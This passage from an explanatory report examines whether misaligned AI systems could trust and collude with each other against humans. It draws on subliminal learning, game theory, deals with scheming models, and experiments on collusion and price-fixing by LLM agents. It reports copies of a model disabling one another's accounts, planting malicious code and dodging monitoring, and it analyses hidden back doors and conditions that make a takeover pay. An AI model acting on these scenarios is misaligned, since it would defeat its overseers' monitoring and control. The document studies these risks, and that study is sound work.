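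*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the student must already contain the same connections between preferences and apparently meaningless patterns in the output. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or rewording the text can destroy the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes related work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. When they left those positions out of the training, the trait mostly did not transfer.

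Subliminal learning needs a common base, so it could make one company's models more alike while leaving its rivals' models largely unaffected. A company often builds many models from one base and may train some of them on text written by others from that base. If the model that wrote the text had an unwanted trait, the company could remove every visible sign of the trait from the text and still pass it on. A rival's model, built from a different base and trained on the same text, would be much less likely to acquire the trait.

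Later experiments mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families, and concluded that there was none in either direction. For instance, a Qwen student named the tiger in 8.4 per cent of its answers before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and in 2.6 per cent afterwards.

Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. They trained many students under varied settings and compared them with control students, which learned from teachers without the preference. The table shows the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the typical size of the effect among them.

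| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

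These medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models was smaller still. The experiments used very small models and tested harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. In one of the two model families, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's general use of language had deteriorated.

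The difference between related and unrelated teachers largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and not just from text the teacher had written. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher had more effect than one built from the student's own base model. Developers commonly use this method to train small models from large ones. They have the probabilities for their own models but usually can't see a rival's in full, so in practice this kind of transfer is easier within a company than between companies.

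Transfer between two related models can also depend on which one is the teacher. In the same experiments, a model with 160 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of changing all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle, but also reports that among 30 traits, related ones tended to transfer together. A student model might therefore acquire traits that nobody thought to test for.

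*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments that used harmless text to pass misalignment from teacher models to students. Researchers had trained the teachers to be misaligned, for example by giving bad medical or financial advice. Transfer was strongest when a model from the teacher's own family had written the text, but it was still substantial when other models had. But a tendency to give bad advice isn't a long-term goal, and two models that share it may have different goals.

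### The same weights on opposite sides

Copies of a model have the same weights, but Anthropic found that they can still end up fighting each other. Its researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate machines and asked each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

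Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping each other's programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another copy's work. A copy of Opus 4.6 writing in Rust planned to have its program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript copy's monitoring would leave it alone.

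The models differed a lot in how the fights ended. Anthropic counted a truce only if all three copies agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached one in 98 per cent of its runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or never ended. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But greater capability didn't reliably make copies more peaceful, as copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict productively.

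In many of the successful truces, the copies recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which language performed best. In one run, the Rust copy looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and gave up the project, although their users had told them to do something else.

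These fights are good evidence that identical weights don't automatically put copies on the same side. An instruction was enough to make them opponents, which is mildly encouraging for a company that assigns one copy to check another. The contests are less encouraging, because copies settled with each other instead of following their users' instructions.

The conflict was also about tasks people had assigned, not anything the model wanted independently of its instructions. Copies that shared a long-term goal might have treated the choice of language as unimportant and cooperated from the start. If three copies of Mythos 5 nearly always make peace, one plausible reason is that training gave them all the same inclination.

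### Whether AI systems would have similar values by default

Carlsmith discusses more lasting goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later. He imagines a model whose goal is to produce a certain data structure, but which can't escape its developer's control. It expects that a model two generations later will be able to escape. If it is confident that the later model will share its goal, it has a reason to hide a back door in some code for that model to use. It can do this without making a deal with the later model, which may not even exist yet.

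Carlsmith expects successive models, and models that different laboratories train in similar ways, to have values much more similar to each other's than to any given human's. He also thinks different fine-tuned versions of one model may have a lot in common. But he thinks training may shape an AI's motivations so strongly that differently trained systems could differ more than people do. He regards similar values as one of the most worrying reasons AI systems might work towards a takeover, but he doesn't give a probability.

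Two systems might not need identical values to take the same side. In the earlier calculation, one AI valued total power at 1,000, its ordinary work at 10 and failure at −100. Suppose it could instead help a second AI with common training take over. If the second AI were certain to succeed, the first would help if it valued that victory at more than 10, or 1 per cent of the value it placed on its own. If the second AI had only an even chance, the first would have to value the victory at more than 120, or 12 per cent.

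Even a close resemblance might not be enough to reach those figures. Carlsmith mentions the argument that small differences between goals can lead to completely different outcomes when a very powerful system pursues them. If so, a successor that wanted a slightly different data structure might produce a world that the earlier model considered almost worthless, as in titotal's example of red and blue paperclips.

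Carlsmith points out that a model that tried to pass its goals on to its successor, as Hubinger suggested, would have to know how and find an opportunity despite the developer's monitoring. The next model would have to do the same. If each had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding (an invented figure), the goal would survive both steps a quarter of the time. Subliminal learning might make this easier, because a teacher model can pass on a trait without trying. The effect would probably be much weaker if the developer trained each new model from fresh starting weights and only on text from the old one.

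AI systems could also favour AI over humans out of something like group loyalty, even if they shared no other goal. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but sees no obvious reason to expect it. Many different goals could lead an AI to want power for itself, whereas loyalty to AI systems in general is a very specific trait for training to produce.

### Copies, relatives and rivals

Hubinger's claim that systems with similar training will be similarly aligned is most likely to hold for copies of the same system. But copies with the same goal won't necessarily help each other, and Anthropic's experiment shows that different instructions can lead them to work against each other, at least on ordinary tasks.

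Models fine-tuned from the same base are harder to judge, because their similarity depends on how much the later training changes them. They start from the same weights, and apparently harmless text passes traits between them more easily than between other models. If company A uses one version of its model to check another, it should avoid training the checker on the other version's output, even after screening the text. Separate training data would prevent that transfer but wouldn't remove a flaw that both versions inherited from their base.

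There is strong evidence that rival developers' models make similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but the evidence on other tasks is mixed. Traits seem to pass only weakly between unrelated models through ordinary text. None of these experiments tests whether such models would develop the same long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks their values would be more like each other's than like a human's, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. If company A uses company B's model to review its own model's work, it currently has better evidence that the two models might miss the same flaws than that they would share the same goals.

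## What misaligned systems would need in order to trust one another

Two misaligned models with different goals might both gain from seizing power together, but each would risk acting alone. If company A's model acts and company B's doesn't, people will probably catch A's model and retrain it or shut it down. Copies of one model face the same risk if each cares mainly about itself. So each system has to judge how likely its partner is to join and how much it would get if they won.

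### When joining pays

Suppose an attempt can succeed only if two systems both take part. Let q be the chance that the partner joins, p the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, V the value of the whole prize to the system that is deciding, s its share of that value, C what it would lose by failing, and N the value of staying loyal to its users. It gains by joining if

q·p·s·V − (1 − q·p)·C > N

This calculation adds a partner to the earlier one for a single system. It also redefines C as the loss from failure and leaves out any reluctance to lie or steal.

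Suppose V = 100, s = 0.5, p = 0.6, C = 20 and N = 10. The table shows how high q must be for joining to be worthwhile, first with these invented figures and then with one of them changed.

| Case | q must be above |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.71 |
| The two systems share goals, so there is nothing to divide (s = 1) | 0.42 |
| A joint attempt is more likely to succeed (p = 0.8) | 0.54 |
| Failure costs twice as much (C = 40) | 0.93 |
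| Loyalty is worth nothing (N = 0) | 0.48 |
| Loyalty is worth more (N = 25) | No value is enough |

Shared goals make colluding much more attractive to a misaligned system, but the system still needs some trust in its partner. It might be sure that the partner wants the same outcome but doubt that the partner will act, perhaps because the partner could mistake the opportunity for a test.

A larger group needs much more trust if its members decide independently. With five partners, all of whom must join, and s still at 0.5, each partner must be about 93.5 per cent likely to join, because 0.935⁵ is about 0.71. If the five always make the same decision, they only need to be about 71 per cent likely to join, and adding partners doesn't raise that figure. But keeping s at 0.5 overstates the larger group's appeal. If all six systems split the prize equally, joining wouldn't be worthwhile, even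 if everyone was certain to join, unless p also rose above about 0.82.

### Repeated dealings

People often trust business partners because they expect to deal with them again. Suppose two AI reviewers regularly check each other's code, and each wants the other to approve something suspicious. If both approve, each scores 2. If only one reports the other, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If both report, each scores 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round each reviewer does better by reporting, whatever the other does.

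If there are many rounds, each can approve for as long as the other does, and report for ever after the first betrayal. Call the score for mutual cooperation a, for betraying a cooperator c, and for mutual betrayal d. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a reviewer values a point in the next round compared with a point now, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. Cooperating for ever is worth a/(1 − δ), while betraying now is worth c + δd/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

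δ ≥ (c − a)/(c − d)

For the two reviewers this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. In titotal's game between rival AI systems, where a lone first strike scored 51 instead of 50, δ would need to be only about 0.03. Rivals could easily keep the peace if they played that game repeatedly, but a first strike is meant to prevent another round.

A takeover attempt has the same problem. Once a partner controls enough servers and factories, nobody may be able to punish it for breaking its word, so in effect δ falls to zero. Both systems can see this in advance. If they know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, or therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know, a partner can still save its betrayal for the most valuable moment. If betrayal at that moment scored 50 instead of 3, δ would have to be about 0.98 to sustain cooperation.

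A long record of cooperation could still be evidence that a partner is competent and willing to take risks. But a system that behaves well in training to gain power later has evidence from its own behavior that a good record can be misleading. Many AI systems also couldn't build a record, because they keep no memory between tasks, as in Drexler's conditions.

### Reading each other's code

Unlike people, computer programs could come to trust each other by reading each other's decision procedures before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then choose a move. Suppose both submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise betray". Both programs then cooperate, and each player scores 2. If one player submits anything else, the other program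 will betray them and they will score at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching, even though they meet only once.

Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff low. Game theorists had already shown something similar for repeated games, but this result holds even when the game is played only once. The sustainable outcomes include mutual betrayal and some very unequal bargains, so although reading code can let the players enforce a bargain, they still have to agree on one.

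Cooperation that requires the programs to be exact copies is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program will make the two betray each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead run the other one to see what it would do, but if the other does the same, neither ever finishes.

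*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that gets around this problem. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise betrays the other program.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this deadlock. By the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so the statement would be true. This meets the theorem's condition, so the statement is provable, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

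FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as the mathematics it relies on is sound. It can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely betray that program and score 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but betrays unconditional cooperators.

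Another approach needs no proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate each other. These programs are less fragile because they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave alike. Such a program can avoid an endless loop of simulations by sometimes cooperating without running one. If it does so at random one time in 20, and otherwise copies what the other program does in a simulation, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

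All of these results assume that one program can find out exactly what the other will do. That is realistic for a few lines of code, but a modern AI model is an enormous set of weights with no readable line that states when it will cooperate. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that wants paperclips and inspects the code of another that wants staples. The second has built in a commitment to share the gains of a takeover. For neural networks, Carlsmith says, the second AI would have to be able to change its own weights in the right way, and the first would have to understand those weights well enough to check the commitment. They would probably also need to have hidden this understanding from humans. He considers these assumptions, especially the first two, quite strong for systems that are only somewhat better than people.

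The secrecy matters because developers could use the same tools. If they could read a commitment in a model's weights, they could detect the conspiracy or offer the systems a verifiable deal of their own.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use. In Anthropic's experiment, copies with identical weights sabotaged each other because they had different instructions. Company A's model would have to inspect all four in company B's model and make sure that company B was running that version.

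### Reasoning alike

Two systems might be able to cooperate without inspecting each other if each expected the other to reason as it does. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that players who are in the same position and reason equally well will reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate or both betray, and each prefers that both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality".

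The reviewers don't have to be perfectly alike to cooperate. Suppose one thinks the other will make the same decision with probability r. It expects a payoff of 2r if it cooperates and 3(1 − r) + r if it betrays the other, so cooperating is better if r is above 75 per cent.

But this calculation treats a reviewer's choice as evidence about the other's, and many decision theorists reject that because the choice doesn't cause the other to do anything. They argue that betrayal scores one point more whatever the other does, so a rational reviewer should betray even if it is sure its twin is reasoning the same way.

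*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent systems would overcome this difficulty. On this view, better reasoners would think more alike because there is one best action for any given goal and situation. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and would know that if it decided to conspire and share the gains honestly, the others would too.

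The essay illustrates this with two criminals whom the police question separately. If they know each other very well, each may guess which alibi the other will choose. A third criminal whom neither knows well will tell a different story, and the police will suspect him, even though the other two had nothing against him. Similarly, the AI systems would leave humans out of the bargain, as Yudkowsky also expects.

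A system might pretend to cooperate while planning a betrayal. The essay argues that if this were a good strategy, every system would find it, and they would all end up worse off. Each would therefore see that this is a bad way to decide and would cooperate honestly.

This answer assumes what the decision theorists dispute. Suppose superintelligent systems all become excellent at prediction but use a decision theory that recommends betrayal. Each will correctly predict that the others will betray it and will betray them too, so the alliance will fail even though they reason exactly alike. In a small example, copies of Claude all betrayed each other at once in Anthropic's repeated game. The essay's argument requires the systems to agree on a particular decision theory, and accurate prediction doesn't seem to guarantee that they would.

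A system in ordinary use may also be unable to do the necessary reasoning. One reader of the essay imagined a superintelligent model that checks a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building. It has no information about who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and its developer has compressed it to run as fast as possible, so it has little computing time to spare for imaginary negotiations. The reader claimed only that these limits would make collusion much harder. They would be less of an obstacle for a system that runs for weeks on a project of its own.

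### Bargains between different generations

Trust is hardest when the partner doesn't exist yet. The last section described a model that hides a back door for a later model because it expects the two to share a goal. *Scheming AIs* also considers the case where the earlier model, which Carlsmith calls GPT-6, and the later one, GPT-8, have different goals. GPT-6 could still hide the back door and keep behaving well so that people have no warning, hoping that GPT-8 will escape, take over and give GPT-6's goal a share of the power.

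GPT-8 would have no ordinary reason to give anything in return, because once it knows about the back door, it can use it and keep everything. Carlsmith compares this to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem in decision theory. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he has nothing more to gain by paying. But if she can tell that he is the kind of person who wouldn't pay, she leaves him in the desert.

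Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI systems would act like a hitchhiker who, once driven out of the desert, pays the driver as promised. GPT-6 would help GPT-8 because it predicted that GPT-8 would return the favour, and GPT-8 would return it because it understood that GPT-6's help had depended on that prediction. The driver can at least look at the hitchhiker, but GPT-6 would have to predict the behaviour of a more capable model that nobody has trained yet. It would also have to predict well enough that its answer would be different if GPT-8 were not going to return the favour.

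Bargains of this kind might also help a model whose goals kept changing during training. Its successive versions could agree to share any future power among all the goals they had held. But Carlsmith notes that if training always ends with the same kind of goal, the earlier versions have little bargaining power.

He doesn't try to estimate how feasible such coordination is, but he thinks it deserves serious attention because humans would have great trouble keeping power if misaligned systems with different goals could easily work together. But he thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to assume that they could, and that they would obviously unite against humans despite the power humans already hold. The assumption makes more sense for systems vastly more capable than people than for somewhat superhuman ones in a world that humans still control.

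### Dividing the gains

Even if both systems join and the attempt succeeds, one might refuse to share the prize. With the original figures, if the partner is certain to join but might keep the whole prize afterwards, the expected value of the half-share falls from 50 to 50 multiplied by the chance that the partner keeps its word. Joining is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60 per cent. If the partner might also not join, the chance must be higher still.

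The two systems couldn't take a broken agreement to court. They might keep similar amounts of power so that each could retaliate if betrayed, but then they would have to worry about a war between them. One critic of the essay on alliances expects such a war, and compares misaligned systems to wartime allies of convenience who turn on each other after a victory. An AI that foresees this should value victory less from the start.

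*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that the systems could instead build a new AI whose goal is a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand all their resources to it. For example, it might devote 60 per cent of its effort to making paperclips and 40 per cent to making staples. If the systems could verify the new AI's goal, they would no longer have to trust one another's promises. Humans couldn't join the arrangement, because in this scenario they don't know how to write down their own values or check whether an AI has them.

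The essay concedes that one of the systems might sabotage the new AI during construction to favour its own goal. It answers that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that cryptography might let each party withhold its approval until it had confirmed the new AI's values. But that check is at least as difficult as reading a partner's weights. The systems would also have to agree on how much weight each goal gets in the mixture, and the one that controlled more resources at the time could demand better terms. If they can't solve these problems before they act, each has to join expecting that they will solve them later.

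### Why a system might deal with humans instead

An AI willing to bargain with another AI could also bargain with people. Humans already own the computers, the money and the companies, so they could pay an AI without first winning a war. Such payment would raise N, the value of staying loyal. With the original figures, an alliance with a completely reliable partner is worth 22, so an honest human offer worth more than 22 would beat it.

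At present, a misaligned system may gain very little from loyalty to people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts people and human-level AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company owns its systems and has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain one whose goals only partly match its own. The AI expects this, so it has a strong incentive to resist. Its resistance gives people more reason to attack it, and each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

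Threatening the AI with further punishment wouldn't help much, since it already expects to be shut down. Under the joining condition, an AI that expects to lose 20 by staying loyal, and would also lose 20 if the attempt failed, does better by joining if there is any chance that its partner will join.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

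These contracts would have to be small and frequent. A single contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Ordinary trade gives each side something to lose by fighting. Suppose that trade with humans is worth 2 a year to an AI, and that the AI values each year 5 per cent less than the one before. All its future trade is then worth 40, well above the 22 it could expect from the alliance.

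The arrangement has the same weakness as repeated dealings between AI systems. If the chance that a joint takeover succeeds rises from 60 to 90 per cent, an alliance with a reliable partner is worth 43, and trade is no longer enough to prevent conflict. Humans also need something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last longer than many people expect, because even AI systems better than people at everything might gain by leaving some work to humans. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

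A more immediate proposal is to pay misaligned systems to reveal themselves. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AI systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. A system that could take over would probably refuse a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option. It can't count on its successors to take over on its behalf, because they may not share its goals. One participant in the discussion of the proposal suggested that developers could vary the data and the order of training from one generation to the next, so that successive misaligned systems would be less likely to share goals. Humans and the early system would then have a common interest in preventing a later system from taking over.

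Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI's inner experience doesn't matter as long as the AI responds to incentives.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a developer asking a misaligned AI that it has withdrawn from use to identify where in its past work its instances had secretly colluded to sabotage safety research. The developer would gain evidence that it could check. In return, the AI would get some resources to spend in the future, when it had expected none because it no longer had any good way to pursue its goals.

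### Whether an AI could believe a human promise

An AI that confesses has to rely on people to treat it as they promised. Suppose the promised reward is worth 30 to the AI, but it loses 20 if the developer breaks the promise and retrains it. If the AI completely trusts its partner, it should confess only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that the developer will keep its promise. If the reward is worth 50, 60 per cent is enough, which is why Redwood Research expects that people would have to offer more generous terms to make up for the AI's doubts. If the AI thinks its partner is only 80 per cent likely to join, it should confess for the reward of 30 once it is 67 per cent sure of the developer.

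An AI has good reasons to be unsure whether an offer from people is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. A developer could show it a fake contract, or make the same offer thousands of times as a test. Under Drexler's precautions, an AI knows little about its situation and sees only filtered messages, so it has trouble trusting other AI systems but has just as little basis for trusting people. An AI that works freely on the internet could check a promise more easily, but it could also more easily find partners for collusion.

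Who makes the promise also matters. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, neither a company nor the people alive today can reliably commit resources that future generations will own. An outside research group may lack the access or authority to give a company's model what it wants. One reader added that a government that took AI risk seriously would object strongly to private individuals negotiating with systems they knew were misaligned.

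Proposals for making promises to an AI credible differ mainly in whom the AI would have to trust. If the law gave AI systems contract rights, the AI would have to trust the courts to enforce them. If a legal trust had a duty to serve the AI's interests, the AI would have to rely partly on the trustees. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that relies more on particular people to keep their word, which could suit an AI that doubts the courts will side with it in an unfamiliar kind of case.

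A deal between a developer and its model requires each to trust the other. The developer can quickly check a confession that points to a hidden back door, but not a promise never to attempt a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over long-term commitments. The time for such deals could also be short. If capabilities rise very fast, a developer may go almost directly from controlling its model so well that it needs no deal to having a model that would not be satisfied by any offer the developer could reasonably make.

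People could satisfy some AI systems with a much smaller share of the world's resources than others. An AI might value the first 1 per cent almost as much as all the rest. But the same AI would also find it easier to share with another AI, because it would think half the world nearly as good as the whole. People would have the advantage of being able to pay it now, without it having to risk a failed takeover. They would still have to be careful about the form of payment, since money or computing power that the AI could spend freely might help it seize power later.

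An offer to reward disclosure could make collusion harder even if no system accepted it. Suppose that each of two systems thought the other 80 per cent likely to join, and that the offer reduced this to 65 per cent because the other might now prefer to confess. With the original figures, joining is worthwhile only if the other system is more than 71 per cent likely to join, so both would stay loyal to the developer. This could happen even if neither system believed the developer's promise, as long as each suspected that the other might.

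## Whether current models collude when they have the chance

In experiments, language models often agree to collude with partners they know almost nothing about, without any of the safeguards a careful conspirator would want. To succeed, they must also hide what they are doing from the people who could stop them, and keep cooperating for as long as the plan takes. A model could be willing to collude but bad at hiding it, or good at hiding things but quick to betray its partner, so a test of one of these traits is weak evidence of the others.

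### Offers of a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models were willing to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze one another for a few turns.

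The researchers offered one player a tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a supply of strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But one refusal stopped an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude turned it down, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

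Acceptance depended heavily on the instructions and the wording. When the researchers stopped telling GPT-4.1 to maximise its score, its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still always accepted the channel. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models each accepted at most 16 per cent of the time, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

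The two models that had always refused often accepted a neutral offer, which gave the pair the same private access without calling it unfair. Claude then took the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. A player who reads such an offer may reasonably think the game allows the tool, so accepting it may not be knowingly cheating. But the models didn't accept every tool offered in neutral wording, and took harmless ones described the same way at most 37 per cent of the time.

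Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the Liar's Bar offers with four newer models, 50 times for each figure below.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

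The newer models refused unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but not consistently. Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but never accepted the unfair hints, so a developer that tested only the hints would wrongly conclude that it refuses to cheat.

The researchers studied how players used the tools in only four models, all of them small. In Liar's Bar, players with the private channel challenged 31 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent in games without tools. Players given the hints were told not to challenge their partners, but players with the channel agreed to this on their own, in 74 per cent of their messages. Such a pact lets a player bluff safely when the next player is their partner. The colluders' average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, while the other players' fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

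### Agreeing to collude and doing it

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are supposed to work as a team, unlike players of Liar's Bar, who are supposed to compete. In one task, agents acting for software engineers discuss who should do which job, and then each agent chooses one. The team scores higher if it completes many important jobs, gives them to engineers with the right skills and avoids duplication.

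Because the task has an explicit team score, the researchers could measure collusion by its results. They start from the team's regret:

regret = best possible team score − actual team score

Suppose the best division of the work would score 60 and the agents achieve 54. The team's regret is 6, but this doesn't show who benefited. The researchers also calculate how much more each agent could have scored by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. If two suspected colluders could each have gained 1 point and the other agents could each have gained 4, the colluders have an advantage of 3. Incompetence can also cause regret, so the researchers compare these figures with those from the same task without the suspected cause of collusion.

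The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. Nobody told them to collude or suggested what the channel was for. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the channel raised this rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may have given them no advantage. Eleven of the 19 models gained some advantage, which is close to the number expected by chance.

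The agents did better when the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint score, and fifteen models then gained an advantage. But Nakamura and colleagues also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then often make ordinary choices.

Anyone who infers danger from transcripts needs to know why this happens. One possible explanation is that the agents were never really colluding. The researchers' example of unprompted collusion is a private message in which one agent tells another which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, much as a good colleague would. On one of the rating scales, even a score of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation.

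Alternatively, the agents may have tried and failed. Colluding agents based on Kimi K2 gained little even when they were allowed to choose first and had better options available. Success also depends on opportunity. In a simulated hospital, colluding groups usually achieved their aims if they included the agent that controlled supplies, while groups of ordinary departments were less successful.

If the rater mistook teamwork for collusion, the transcripts make the danger look greater than it is. But if the agents wanted to collude and lacked the skill or a useful position, the transcripts are a warning about more capable models and agents with more important jobs.

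Collusion can also go unnoticed in transcripts. Some pairs gained an advantage even though the rater saw little sign of a plot in their messages. Across the 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues found no clear relationship between how collusive the conversations looked and how much the pair gained. A developer that ranked models by how their conversations looked could therefore easily worry about the wrong one.

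### What communication and pressure do to prices

Market experiments have a similar problem, because some measure what sellers say and others measure what they charge. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an early simulation that mostly measured talk. It tested 13 models current in 2025. Three sellers and three buyers traded for eight rounds and could send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise profit and didn't mention coordination.

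Every model formed cartels in some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns making the most profitable sale. OpenAI's o3 rated each game's record from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. The results don't include a comparable rate for games without messages, or show how much the agreements raised prices. The agents were also told that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious.

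*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) did make these comparisons, using GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the auctions, five sellers and five buyers could revise their offers in each of 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The table gives averages for the experiments on messages and pressure.

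| Sellers' situation | Price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning that a regulator is watching | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both the warning and the pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher prices and set them closer together. But the effect on the prices buyers paid was small, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Sellers who could send messages also seem to have earned less overall, even though they made more on each lot, so they must have sold fewer lots.

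Pressure had a much bigger effect. The chief executive's message said management was scoring sellers on their average price and would decommission any that didn't maintain healthy margins. Prices rose by nearly $6, and the warning about the regulator no longer made much difference. However, a seller that wants to avoid being switched off has a good reason to charge more whether or not the others do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may not have been collusion.

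Mixing the two companies' models didn't reliably prevent coordination either. Mixed groups charged slightly less than groups of GPT-4.1 sellers but earned about as much.

### Keeping prices high

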